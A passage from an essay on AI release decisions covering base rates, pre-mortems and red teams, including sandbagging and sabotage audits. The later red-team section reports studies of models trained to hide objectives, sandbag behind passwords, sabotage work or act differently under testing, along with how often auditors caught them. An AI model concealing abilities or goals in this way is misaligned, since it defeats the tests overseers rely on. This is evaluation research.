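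Every finished railway has a final cost, and most cost more than planned, so a few dozen railways are enough to show a pattern. Severe harm from an AI model is much rarer than a cost overrun. Suppose a company finds 40 past releases comparable to the one it is considering, none of which led to a severe incident. The new release could still lead to one, even though the observed rate is zero.

One way to see how large the risk could be is to ask which rates would make such a clean record surprising. If each release has a probability *p* of causing a severe incident, the chance of 40 releases without one is (1 − *p*)⁴⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/40, or 7.5%. Statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three: after *n* cases without an event, the upper bound on the rate, at 95% confidence, is roughly 3/*n*. (For 40 cases the exact figure is 7.2%.)

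Laplace's rule of succession gives a single estimate instead of a bound. It adds one imaginary case with the event and one without. After *s* events in *n* cases, the estimated probability of the event in the next case is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). With no events in 40 releases, the estimate is 1/42, or 2.4%.

Suppose only 10 of the 40 releases were comparable. Those 10 also had no severe incidents, but the smaller sample raises the upper bound to about 30% and Laplace's estimate to 8.3%. The table adds a class of 100 and compares each result with the 5% break-even point from the example in which a false go is 19 times as bad as a false no-go.

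| Releases in the class, none with a severe incident | Upper bound (rule of three) | Laplace's estimate | Against a break-even point of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1.0% | Both figures favour release |
| 40 | 7.5% | 2.4% | The estimate favours release, but the bound is too high to rule out holding back |
| 10 | about 30% | 8.3% | Both figures favour holding back |

No one has learned anything new about the model between one row and the next. The decision changes because someone has redrawn the class.

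The break-even formula needs an estimate, so Laplace's figure is the one to use. The upper bound shows how little a short record can rule out. Laplace's rule, however, assumes that every rate from 0% to 100% is initially equally likely, which is too pessimistic for most kinds of catastrophe. A common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, adds half a case of each outcome, where Laplace's rule adds a whole one. For the class of 10, it gives 4.5% instead of 8.3%, which is just low enough to favour release. With so few cases, a technical choice unfamiliar to most executives could determine whether the model is released.

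Larger stakes make the problem worse. If a false go were 999 times as bad as a false no-go, the break-even point would be 0.1%, and a company would need about 3,000 clean releases to bring the upper bound that low. A base rate can't show that a catastrophe is that unlikely, so a company would need other evidence, such as a demonstration that the model lacks the dangerous ability.

The calculation also assumes that people would have noticed any severe incident and traced it to the model. If they would have done so only half the time, the 40 clean releases count as 20, and the upper bound doubles to 15%. Recent releases have had little time to cause harm. The releases are not independent either, because models from one company share training methods and safeguards, and a shared fault could stay hidden until an attacker finds it.

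The reference class supplies only the starting estimate. Suppose a red team then makes a discovery that is four times as likely with a dangerous release as with a safe one. The discovery multiplies the odds of danger by four, so Laplace's 2.4%, or odds of 1 to 41, becomes 4 to 41, or 8.9%. With the class of 10 as the starting point, the same discovery raises the estimate from 8.3% to 27%. Evidence can outweigh the choice of class only if it is strong, and somebody has to judge how much more likely it is with a dangerous model than with a safe one.

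### When the past models were weaker

Any case belongs to many classes, which often have different base rates. Statisticians call this the reference-class problem. A new model might be grouped with all frontier releases, the company's own releases, models of similar size, or models with similar hacking ability. Batselier and Vanhoucke tried four classes for the one project they studied, from construction in general down to office finishing works. Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam (2021), in *Practical application of reference class forecasting for cost and time estimations*, interviewed 76 project managers about what makes two projects similar. For AI models, the obvious property to match is dangerous capability, which is also the property that changes fastest.

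Consider a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. If none of the 40 earlier models could do this, their clean record is almost no evidence about the new one's safety, just as years of safe driving at 30 miles an hour are little evidence about the safety of driving at 100. The reference class is then empty, and Laplace's rule gives 50%, which is just its starting assumption. If two of the earlier models could do this, the reference class has two members and the rule gives 25%.

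Reference-class forecasting can make forecasts about a frontier model too optimistic if the reference class consists of weaker models, because a frontier model often differs from earlier ones in ways that make it more dangerous. In construction, people who insist that their project is different are usually justifying an optimistic budget, and the outside view corrects that optimism.

The record of releases includes only models that somebody judged safe enough to release, so it is a poor guide to a model that has worried its testers. A count of incidents per release would also exclude incidents involving unreleased models, such as the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face, so internal deployments need their own reference class.

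Public collections such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI incidents monitor rely mainly on press reports. Forecasters can count the incidents in them, but to calculate a base rate they also need a consistent definition of a severe incident and the number of comparable releases that caused no harm. Companies can see misuse of their own models that never reaches the press, but they know much less about their rivals' models, and they would need that information to enlarge the reference class.

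### What Meta means by a reference class

Meta's scaling framework uses "reference class" differently from forecasters, to mean models from Meta and other developers that are comparable to a new frontier model. Staff identify these models after setting out the abilities they expect the new model to have, how they plan to deploy it and how much computing power it will need. They use the comparable models to anticipate risks, choose tests and judge whether existing safeguards might apply. They also evaluate the comparable models and publish the results alongside those of the new one.

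Meta compares the model with its reference class throughout development, which is a good way to catch surprises because an unexpected result can prompt further tests. But this reference class shows what similar models can do, not how often releasing them led to harm, which is the base rate. A new model could match its class on every test even if the whole class was unsafe. The two ideas are easy to confuse because people often use "base rate" and "reference class" interchangeably, as Metaculus' *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?* points out.

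Meta comes closer to a base rate when it assesses the risk that remains after mitigations, because reviewers then consider reported incidents involving other relevant models. Its framework does not require them to count the releases without incidents or calculate a rate. They might also find few relevant cases to count. The framework covers a catastrophic outcome only if nobody could bring it about in the same way, at the same scale or cost, without general-purpose AI, so older disasters can't supply a direct base rate.

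Meta makes some allowance for this. A model can reach Meta's highest risk threshold by introducing new catastrophic dangers whose likelihood the company cannot "adequately characterize or bound", so the lack of a usable record counts against a release. A company that relied on base rates alone could easily treat an absence of past incidents as reassurance.

### Where base rates can help a release decision

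Base rates are more useful for events that happen often. A company could record how many of its launches led to a serious jailbreak within a month, or how often users found abilities that its testers had missed. If 12 of the last 20 launches led to such a jailbreak, a team that puts the chance at 10% for the next launch should have to explain what has changed. Flyvbjerg applied the same rule to construction, where managers could add less than the standard amount to their cost estimates only if they had evidence that they estimated costs significantly better than their predecessors. The company can score the forecasts after release, as a later section on decision journals explains.

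The evidence on delay applies most directly to safety testing, which is a project with a deadline. If earlier rounds of testing took 50% longer than planned, the next one probably will too. A company that has already announced a launch date will then have to postpone the launch or cut the testing short. It takes almost no effort to compare past rounds with their schedules before setting the date.

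It is less certain that the method can withstand commercial pressure. Flyvbjerg thought it had little potential where forecasters deliberately distort their figures, unless they face penalties for it. Kahneman told Park that it could correct even deliberate distortion, provided that independent agencies checked the forecasts. Park's results support Kahneman's view, but they come from British local authorities seeking money from a government that had set the figures for them, whereas an AI company chooses its own reference class. The company should at least have someone outside the launch team choose the class before the test results arrive, and should also show the decision-maker the estimate from a narrower class.

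## Imagining the failure with a pre-mortem

A base rate shows how often similar releases have gone wrong, but not how this one might. To explore that, a company can hold a pre-mortem, in which the team imagines that the release has failed and explains why. The psychologist Gary Klein began running pre-mortems in the 1980s at his research company. Most projects there went well, but after the few that disappointed, his staff met to discuss what had gone wrong. Klein wondered why they didn't hold that meeting at the start. He said on a New York Fed podcast about banking culture that he never expected the technique to catch on. It caught on after he described it to managers in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007) and Daniel Kahneman talked about it at Davos.

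### Klein's procedure

Klein runs the exercise at the end of a kickoff meeting, once everyone knows the plan and their own part in it. It takes about 20 minutes.

1. The person running the session tells the team that an infallible crystal ball shows the project some months from now, and that it has failed disastrously. The ball does not show why.
2. Everyone spends two minutes alone writing down every reason they can think of. Klein found that one minute frustrated people and that many ran out of ideas after two.
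3. The project leader reads out one reason. Each person then adds one that nobody has mentioned, and the team keeps going round until it has recorded them all.
4. Everyone takes another two minutes to write down what they personally could do to prevent these failures. Klein added this step after people complained that the exercise worked too well and deflated teams that were ready to start.
5. The project manager goes through the list and strengthens the plan.

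In one of Klein's examples, a team was preparing to give new algorithms to military air-campaign planners. A member who had said nothing during the long kickoff meeting wrote that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers had already written a much faster version but had been reluctant to mention it. The pre-mortem brought out two facts that people in the room already knew, rather than new predictions.

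Klein has the leader go first because a leader who criticises the plan shows everyone else that they can too. This is unusual advice. Seides, in *Capital Allocators*, a guide for professional investors, tells leaders to hold back their views until others have spoken, but makes an exception for pre-mortems. The exception is reasonable because everyone has already written a list without the leader's influence, although people can still choose not to read out the awkward items. Koller and Lovallo, who write about corporate decisions, would not let the chief executive or the project's champion run the session. A company can follow both Klein's advice and theirs by having an outsider run the session and the leader read first.

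### Certainty and permission

One of Klein's two explanations for why the technique works is that the team treats the failure as certain. A team that has spent two hours on a plan will tend to answer "no" if someone asks whether the plan has any problems. When the team assumes the plan has already failed, it no longer has to judge whether the plan will work and can only explain why it didn't.

The other is permission to voice doubts. Patty McDermott of MITRE, a US research organisation, saw Klein demonstrate the need for it at a workshop in 2022. He showed the audience an agenda and asked for comments, but nobody offered any. He then asked who had silently questioned the agenda, and, as McDermott recalls, "hands shot up", including hers. In a pre-mortem, people gain respect by finding a problem that others have missed, so they compete to raise doubts they would otherwise keep to themselves.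 Klein thinks colleagues also take these doubts more seriously than those of an assigned critic, who may only be playing a part.

Two small experiments help to separate these explanations. *Premortem*, by Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, describes an experiment in which 53 students read an email from their university's IT department telling them to change their passwords within five days because of a possible security breach. Some students imagined that this plan had completely failed, some that it had completely succeeded, and the rest did an unrelated task. Confidence in the plan fell most among those who imagined failure, and only they differed from the control group. The two imagined outcomes were equally certain, so certainty alone does not make people less confident, and they also have to think about failure.

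In the second experiment, 43 students did a pre-mortem either alone or in a group, and Keysor and colleagues found no significant difference in confidence between the two conditions. People who work alone don't need permission to speak, so the fall in confidence does not seem to depend on permission. But the students had no boss or product launch to worry about. These experiments could not test whether permission matters more in a company, though it probably does, because a safety researcher there may know something that the head of product would rather not hear.

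### Where the 30% figure comes from

Klein wrote in 2007 that prospective hindsight, imagining that an event has already occurred, increases people's "ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Others have repeated the figure ever since. It comes from a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, in which people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons or, as Collins points out in *The premortem*, measure whether they were correct. They claimed only that looking back from an imagined future "might improve decision-making", as quoted in the Journal of Accountancy.

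A team that would have listed ten reasons can therefore expect to list about thirteen. The extra three might include the one that matters, or they might be variations on the first ten that take up the testers' time.

### Confidence falls, then recovers

*Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010), the most frequently cited trial, measured confidence in a plan. In it, 178 university students, each in one of five conditions, assessed a lockdown plan for an outbreak of H1N1 flu. According to Collins, imagining that the plan had failed lowered confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. The students then proposed solutions, and confidence rose again, most in the pre-mortem group.

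That rise would be sensible if the solutions worked, but the students had only written them down. A release team could easily make the same mistake by listing "better jailbreak filter" as a mitigation and feeling reassured before anyone has built the filter. The decision-maker should ask the team for its risk estimate before the mitigation step, and let the estimate fall only for safeguards that someone has tested.

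The fall in confidence is not necessarily an improvement either. Every student in these experiments judged the same plan, so we can't tell from the results whether a pre-mortem lowers confidence more for bad plans than for good ones. If it doubled every estimate of risk, a company that correctly put the risk of a launch at 3% would raise its estimate to 6%. With a break-even point of 5%, it would then wrongly hold the model back.

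A larger set of studies, by researchers who had no part in developing the technique, also found that confidence fell. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2022) reports three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 people recruited online. Participants predicted basketball results (937 people) or fantasy football results (708), set a health goal (615), or estimated how many anagrams they would solve (85). Some then imagined that they had done badly and listed at least two reasons. The comparison groups imagined doing well, imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or did nothing.

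People who imagined doing badly became less confident, especially compared with those who imagined doing well. But they blamed their imagined failures more on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, than on their own skill or effort. When participants then had a chance to improve their results, for instance by doing more research or changing a prediction, those who had done a pre-mortem were no more likely to take it.

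Bad luck is often a fair explanation for a wrong basketball prediction, and these participants worked alone, without the final step in which Klein's teams write down what they can do. The finding is still worrying for AI companies, because an executive who blames an imagined disaster on "a determined attacker" or "a reckless competitor" has accepted that the launch could go badly but has found no reason to change it.

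### Do teams find the risks that matter?

The best test of whether pre-mortems find real dangers comes from engineering. *How to Catch a Black Swan*, Gallop's dissertation, compared them with ordinary brainstorming and also led to a 2016 paper with Willy and Bischoff. According to Collins, the researchers randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six and trained each team in one of the two techniques. Each team then had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact.

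A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which technique each team had used. A risk counted as high quality only if it scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility. Pre-mortem teams identified significantly more of these risks and recommended more effective changes to the plan. The scenario came from a real case in which the original planners had missed some potentially catastrophic problems, and the pre-mortem teams were also better at spotting those.

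This is much stronger evidence than a count of reasons, because the panel could compare the answers with what had happened. It still comes from one scenario and only about 17 to 25 teams, at four to six people each. Experienced engineers could also work out the torpedo's problems from what they knew, whereas a release team may be trying to foresee how a model will behave with an ability no earlier model had.

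The pre-mortem's advantage over other ways of thinking about failure is less consistent. In an experiment at Michigan Technological University, 72 people evaluated their group's plan for an engineering task, using either a pre-mortem or a worst-case scenario. The two methods produced similar numbers of reasons for failure and solutions, but of different kinds. In a second experiment, with 82 people and a complicated, unfamiliar plan, the pre-mortem produced more reasons. Groups also came up with more solutions than individuals did. Because the two methods can produce different kinds of answers, a company team that has already written out its worst cases for a Safeguards Report may still learn something from a pre-mortem.

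The Energy Facility Contractors Group, an association of US Department of Energy contractors, reviewed 39 pre-mortems from routine use at the Savannah River Site, a nuclear facility. According to its report, *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, the sessions identified 1,232 risks, an average of 32 per session, and took about three hours each, including the discussion of remedies. Of the 425 risks that projects entered in their official registers, 313 (74%) came from pre-mortems. Later reviews, which went through each project activity by activity, found the other 112.

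The 74% overstates the technique's advantage. The pre-mortem came first, so it was credited with every obvious risk, and no comparison group used another method first. The other 26%, which later reviews found, may be more informative for AI companies. About the same share of these risks were serious as of those found by the pre-mortems, so a company that relied on a pre-mortem alone would probably miss some of the worst ones. Companies that use pre-mortems should still go through every route to severe harm systematically.

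### From a list to a changed plan

Researchers watched teams carry out their plans in only one of these experiments. In this field test, 52 US Army cadets worked in teams on six timed exercises, using a short pre-mortem for half of them and their usual planning method for the rest. With the pre-mortem, they committed fewer fouls and were less likely to fixate on one approach, and they took no longer overall. *Premortem light*, an earlier report on the cadets, adds that their plans were better with the pre-mortem. This is the best evidence that the technique can improve results as well as opinions, although the cadets were deciding how to do an exercise rather than whether to do it.

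Teams with more invested in a plan may be less willing to change it. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) followed ten teams, with 68 members in total, through a year-long project to build a video game. Each team did a pre-mortem early on, listing an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 ways of dealing with them. Many teams worried that their game was too complex, with too many levels or branching storylines, but few simplified it. AI developers could likewise add mitigations to a release plan while keeping its features and date.

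Kahneman expected roughly this. In an interview quoted in Adam Smith, Esq.'s *The Premortem* (2017), he guessed that a pre-mortem on a plan about to be adopted generally "won't cause it to be abandoned", but that people would probably make small and useful changes. Koller and Lovallo go further and place the exercise after the decision to proceed. They say its purpose is to reduce risks, not to reopen the decision. They think this is part of why it works, because people can discuss problems without seeming to attack the project.

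When a pre-mortem's list of possible failures can stop a launch, people who want the launch have a reason to keep their worst doubts off it. They may speak more freely if the list has no such power, but then the exercise won't prevent a mistaken release. A company can reduce this problem by inviting people who have no stake in the launch date. Savannah River's teams sometimes include a "wild card", an experienced person with no direct connection to the project.

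### Misuse in finance and government

Many investment firms have adopted pre-mortems, but Klein thinks they often use them badly. In 2019 he and two former investors who teach finance, Paul Sonkin and Paul Johnson, wrote *Rendering a Powerful Tool Flaccid: The Misuse of Premortems on Wall Street*. The manuscript was unpublished when Gandhi and colleagues cited it. All three discussed it with the investor Ted Seides in *Conducting Pre-Mortem Analysis*, an episode of the Capital Allocators podcast that covers how to run the exercise properly and where it falls short.

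Seides later described a procedure in his book for investment teams, who hold the pre-mortem once the case for an investment is complete. At the end, the chief investment officer adjourns the meeting, reconsiders the decision and may change it. This suits a release decision better than Koller and Lovallo's version, because the person who can say no has to reconsider after hearing the possible reasons for failure.

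John Huston, who managed a fund for start-ups in Ohio, told the Journal of Accountancy that pre-mortems brought up risks his team would not normally have considered and added "an extra level of certainty" to its decisions. That certainty may have been justified if the team had dealt with those risks. But a team can also feel safer just because it has held the meeting, as has happened with safety checklists in other fields.

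Miller and Rosenblum (2017), writing about US national security strategy for the Atlantic Council, are enthusiastic about pre-mortems. Miller led a red team that reviewed a couple of dozen military concepts, and they recall that the team learned something new from the exercise every time. But they warn that in government the results may leak, and that participants may use the exercise to water down a strategy or drag out the process in a futile effort to remove all risk. They therefore ran theirs within a trusted group and kept no written record.

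An AI company has similar reasons for secrecy, since a list of ways its model could kill people would look bad in a newspaper or a lawsuit. But without a record, nobody can check later whether the team foresaw a failure or whether anyone followed up. A reasonable compromise is to record each cause, the check it led to and the result, but not who suggested the cause.

### A sample pre-mortem for a release

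A pre-mortem for a model release needs a more specific prompt than one for an ordinary project. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* reports that when one technology company imagined the failure of a new analytics system, the biggest problems it identified were organisational, such as getting senior managers to sign off. Likewise, an AI team that is asked why a launch "failed" might talk about slow sales. The prompt should specify that the release caused serious harm, but not what kind, so that the team considers dangers beyond those it has already tested for.

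Suppose that a company plans to release a model with strong hacking ability on 1 March. The person running the session could read out the following:

> It is 1 September. We released the model on 1 March, as planned. It caused serious harm, and we had to withdraw it. We are certain this happened, but we do not know what the harm was or how it came about. Take ten minutes and write down every explanation you can think of. Include at least three causes that we controlled and three that we did not. Name the test, safeguard or decision involved. Put a star next to anything you already know to be true.

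Ten minutes is longer than Klein allows, but the causes need more detail. Savannah River's teams write for up to 20 minutes. The two kinds of cause come from a version of the exercise by Annie Duke, a former professional poker player who co-wrote *Problems with Premortems*. According to Intent HQ's *How to make better decisions*, each person lists three to five causes within the team's control and three to five outside it. This stops people from blaming everything on outsiders. The table gives some invented answers.

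| Why the release failed | Who controlled the cause | What the company could do before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Testers tried jailbreaks in twelve languages, and attackers used a thirteenth | The company | Test more languages, starting with those in which the safeguards are weakest |
| Engineers changed the model after the last test for dangerous abilities | The company | Repeat the tests on the exact version it will release |
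| A large customer had an exemption from the safeguards, and criminals stole its access keys | The company | List all exemptions and cancel any that nobody monitors |
| Staff saw the model get round a restriction during internal use, but nobody told the reviewers | The company | Ask every internal team for incidents before the reviewers make a recommendation |
| Someone published free software that made the model much better at long attacks | Outsiders | Test the model with the best public software, and assume that better software will follow |
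| Hospitals had not fixed a software flaw that the model could exploit | Outsiders | Give defenders access first, and delay public access until they have had time to fix such flaws |
| Attackers used a rival's model to write jailbreaks faster than staff could block them | Outsiders | Attack the safeguards with rival models, and decide in advance how much misuse would lead to restrictions |

The company can do something about all seven causes, including the three that came from outsiders. So the last column matters more than the middle one, and the team should fill it in for every cause before the session ends.

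The stars separate what people know from what they imagine. If an engineer stars the fourth answer, the model has actually got round a restriction, and the reviewers have new evidence about its safety. An answer without a star is only a possibility for someone to check. A vivid story about hospitals should not by itself raise the estimate of risk, because it is not evidence that the events will happen.

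In Duke's version, participants also estimate a probability for each cause. These numbers are easy to misread because they are conditional on the release having failed. Suppose the base rate of severe incidents is 2.4%, and the team thinks that an untested language would explain a quarter of them. The chance of a severe incident from that cause is then 0.25 × 2.4%, or 0.6%. Teams that forget to multiply by the base rate can overestimate the risk. If thirty imagined causes each had an independent 1% chance of leading to disaster, the total risk would be 26% (1 − 0.99³⁰), which hardly any participant would believe.

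A pre-mortem on the launch looks only for ways that releasing the model could be a mistake. The team can spend ten more minutes imagining that the company held the model back and listing reasons this turned out to be a mistake. Perhaps the test that blocked the release measured the wrong thing, or hospitals were hacked through flaws that the model would have found for them. If the second list is more convincing than the first, the company may have a reason to release the model with limits. Comparing the lists also guards against people trying to remove all risk, which worries Miller and Rosenblum.

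### Early enough to move the date

EFCOG advises holding a pre-mortem when the team knows enough about the project but has not committed to steps it can't reverse. For a model release, the latest useful date depends on the slowest remedy the team might need. If it would take three weeks to retrain a safeguard, two to attack it again and one for the reviewers to read the results, the company has to hold the session at least six weeks before launch. If it held the session a week before launch, it could only release the model as it is, restrict access or miss the date.

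The session should also come before the company announces the date or promises the model to customers, since either makes it harder to delay the release. Some causes need attention even earlier. The untested language in the table, for example, is a gap in the test plan, which is easiest to fix while staff are still writing the plan. A company could therefore hold one session when it sets its release criteria, before large-scale internal use begins, and another once it has drafted the reports on the model's abilities and safeguards. The people who make the recommendation and the executive who decides should both get the list from the second session along with the reports.

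Before the second session, the company should decide which answers would postpone the launch. One workable rule is to postpone it if any starred answer casts doubt on a release criterion, until someone has investigated that answer. For an open release, the investigation has to finish before the company releases the weights.

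## Red teams that test the model and red teams that test the decision

A pre-mortem is limited by what its participants can imagine. A red team goes further by trying to cause a failure or to show that the case for release does not hold. Red teaming began in military war games, then spread to cybersecurity and later to AI. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes it as a critical thinking exercise about whether a proposed solution will work, and criticises AI developers for narrowing it to a search for technical flaws.

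Model red teams attack a model to find harmful behaviour or weak safeguards. Decision red teams challenge the evidence and reasoning behind a proposed decision. Suppose a Safeguards Report states that a filter blocks 99% of requests for help with weapons. A model red team would try to get past the filter, while a decision red team would ask who chose the requests, whether testers ran them on the version that customers will get, and whether 99% is enough against someone who can try a thousand times.

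### What it means when a model red team finds nothing

When a red team finds a jailbreak, the company knows that the model has a fault, but when the team finds nothing, either the model is sound or the team was not good enough. A team that catches only one in five faulty models will pass the other four, so its clean report is weak evidence of safety (a later section calculates how weak).

For years AI companies had little idea how often their red teams missed problems. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer and Sinha, January 2024) surveyed the industry's exercises and the research on them. It accepted that companies might use red teams effectively in private, but argued that presenting them as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater", measures that make people feel safer without making them safer. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) acknowledged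 many open questions about how to run red teams and "a healthy dose of skepticism" about how well they worked.

Researchers have since begun to measure this by planting faults. In an auditing game, one group trains a model to misbehave in a particular way and another tries to discover how. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do whatever it believed its automated scoring system would reward, even when users would not want it, and to keep this goal secret. Three of the four teams that investigated the model worked out the goal, and all three could examine its internal workings and training data. The fourth team could only talk to the model, as a customer would, and did not find the goal.

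Four teams are too few to prove that access made the difference, and people can't play again once they know the answer. Anthropic therefore gave the same game to AI agents, as *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes. A single agent found the goal 13% of the time. Many agents working in parallel and pooling their findings found it 42% of the time. Tools for reading the model's internals and searching its training data were key to winning, which supports the idea that the fourth human team lost because it lacked access. The researchers had used this same game to develop the agents, so the agents might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

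### Faults that try to stay hidden

The UK AI Security Institute ran a harder game about sandbagging, which is when a model conceals what it can do. A sandbagging model could pass every test for dangerous abilities and still have them. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models. Two underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. After 160 person-hours, the testers had classified only one of the five correctly, having missed one sandbagger and accused all three honest models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they caught the missed sandbagger but still got three of the five wrong.

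A more encouraging result was that training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer from a test brought out its full ability on that test. Some honest models improved too, so the method is poor at identifying sandbaggers, but a company does not need to identify them if it can bring out every model's full ability. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers do this training before relying on test scores. They also warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that has its own reasons for hiding an ability.

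Anthropic's auditors did much better against models that did not hide. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two benign ones. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher with a similar role in the company's real audits then had two hours to judge the models, and he classified all five correctly. He was more than 97% confident about the saboteurs and said he would "try hard to block broad deployment".

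The agent's summary reports exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two, including statements that they intended sabotage, but it left this evidence out when it condensed thousands of conversations into a report and a set of average scores. The researcher found the evidence by reading the most suspicious conversations himself. An executive who saw only the summary would have had no reason to hold back the other two, so a company should give the decision-maker the worst individual transcripts along with the averages.

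How often auditors succeed depends heavily on how the fault got into the model. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. An AI investigator using ordinary conversation included the right answer among its ten guesses 35.5% of the time, and the best additional tool raised this to 58%. Its success rate across all the tools averaged 51% on the easiest group of models but only 22% on the hardest, which had learned the behaviour from examples and then received the stronger training against confessing it. Nobody knows which group a future frontier model would resemble. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one might find more.

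Another difficulty is that models may notice they are being tested. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured how hard it was to tell audit conversations from real use. Giving the auditing agent real codebases and instructions raised the average realism score from 4.6% to 32.8%. The models cheated on their tasks about as often as before, so in this case the artificial tests had probably not hidden much cheating. Such tests could still hide the misbehaviour of a model that behaved well only when it knew it was being observed.

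These studies don't give a single catch rate that a company can apply to its own red team, because the rate depends on the fault as well as the team. A company can measure its own rates by slipping doctored models into its normal process, as Anthropic did. Some of these models should hide their faults, and others should be harmless but have odd habits, so that the company can also count false alarms. When the red team finds nothing, its report could then include how many planted faults of each kind the team had recently caught.

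### Faults in the evidence

Red-teaming a model well doesn't help if someone miscalculates the results or draws the wrong conclusion from them. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested whether reviewers notice such flaws. An expert did ten AI safety projects honestly, then repeated them with deliberate flaws meant to change the main conclusion. The twelve flawed versions contained 33 flaws in total. Each of 25 auditors received the complete record of one or more projects and had 90 minutes per project, AI assistance and unlimited computing power.

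The auditors did little better than chance at telling flawed projects from honest ones. In a randomly chosen pair of audits, one of each kind, the flawed project had the higher suspicion rating 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Auditors fully identified a flaw in 17% of the cases in which they could have, and nobody even partly identified 16 of the 33 flaws. Reviewers who find one error may feel that they have done their job. In one project, four of five auditors fully identified a serious flaw and the fifth partly did, but all five missed two others that were just as serious.

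The best AI models probably did better than the human auditors, although the models could not run experiments. Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified 32% of the flaws and rated the flawed project as more suspicious 73% of the time, but with only ten projects, its advantage over humans could be due to chance. Different reviewers also found different flaws. On a scale that gave half credit for a partial diagnosis, a typical human audit scored 22%. Pooling the three to six audits of each project raised the score to 47%, assuming somebody could tell the correct diagnoses from the wrong ones.

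This was a hard test, because the saboteur knew the honest results and was trying to avoid detection. Honest mistakes may be easier to find. But a member of a safety committee could easily spend less than 90 minutes on any one study in a Capabilities Report, and might not have the full record of the work. Suspicion alone is a poor reason to stop a launch. Shenoy and colleagues estimate that if 1% of projects were sabotaged, only about 1.6% of those that auditors flagged would be flawed. A decision red team should therefore have to name the error and say how to correct it.

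### Techniques from intelligence analysis

US intelligence agencies have tried for decades to make analysts challenge their own reasoning, and put more effort into it after wrongly concluding in 2002 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. They call their methods structured analytic techniques. One of the best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed. The analyst lists every plausible explanation and the evidence, then marks whether each piece of evidence fits each explanation. The analyst sets aside evidence that fits every explanation, since it can't help to choose between them, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it rather than the one with the most evidence for it.

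Here is how a release team might use it for a model that did badly on a test of biological weapons knowledge. The entries are invented.

| Evidence | The model lacks the ability | Testers failed to draw the ability out | The model is hiding the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| It scored low on the test | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| It does well on closely related, harmless tasks | Fits poorly | Fits | Fits |
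| Its score stays low after training on a few correct answers | Fits | Fits poorly | Fits poorly |

The low score would probably be the main finding in the Capabilities Report, but it fits all three explanations. The training result is more useful, and a team that filled in the table early might decide to run the training experiment.

Analysts who use the technique have not become more accurate, though its logic is sensible. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use it or not on a problem with known correct probabilities. Those trained in it skipped some of its steps. The evidence was mixed on whether it reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, and the technique may have made judgments less consistent and less accurate.

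*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018), which probably draws on the same analysts, reports that those using the technique were better at judging which information was useful, but slightly less accurate in their conclusions than those who used no particular method. The researchers got better results by adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging them across analysts, which cut the average error by 61%. A company could do the same in an afternoon by asking each reviewer for separate probabilities before they meet.

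Chang, Berdini and colleagues (2018) explain in *Restructuring structured analytic techniques in intelligence* why such methods might backfire. Most of them counter one bias but include no check for overcorrection. An analyst who learns to be less overconfident may become underconfident, much as a release team that hears only about dangers may start to hold back models it should release. Breaking a problem into a grid of small judgments can also add random error, because each judgment is another chance to be inconsistent. The paper's main criticism is that agencies adopted these techniques without testing whether they helped.

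*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2016), from the US research organisation RAND, similarly found that the agencies did not systematically evaluate the techniques. In a small sample of intelligence reports, those that used the techniques considered a broader range of outcomes and implications. This helps if the danger is an overlooked outcome, but RAND's comparison could not show that the broader reports were more often right.

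This research tested methods that a red team might use, mostly with individuals working alone. None of it tested an independent team assigned to attack a colleague's conclusion. So a company has reason to appoint capable critics and give them time, but little reason to make them fill in a matrix.

### A red team that won too early

Even a red team that finds a serious weakness may not change the plan. The best-known case is Millennium Challenge, a war game that the US military held in the summer of 2002 to test new ideas about how to fight. It cost about $250 million and involved more than 13,000 people. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the opposing force, which represented a country in the Persian Gulf. Zenko (2015), in *Millennium Challenge*, describes how Van Riper sent orders by motorcycle messenger to avoid electronic surveillance. When the American side demanded his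 surrender, he attacked first with missiles and small boats and sank much of its fleet, including an aircraft carrier.

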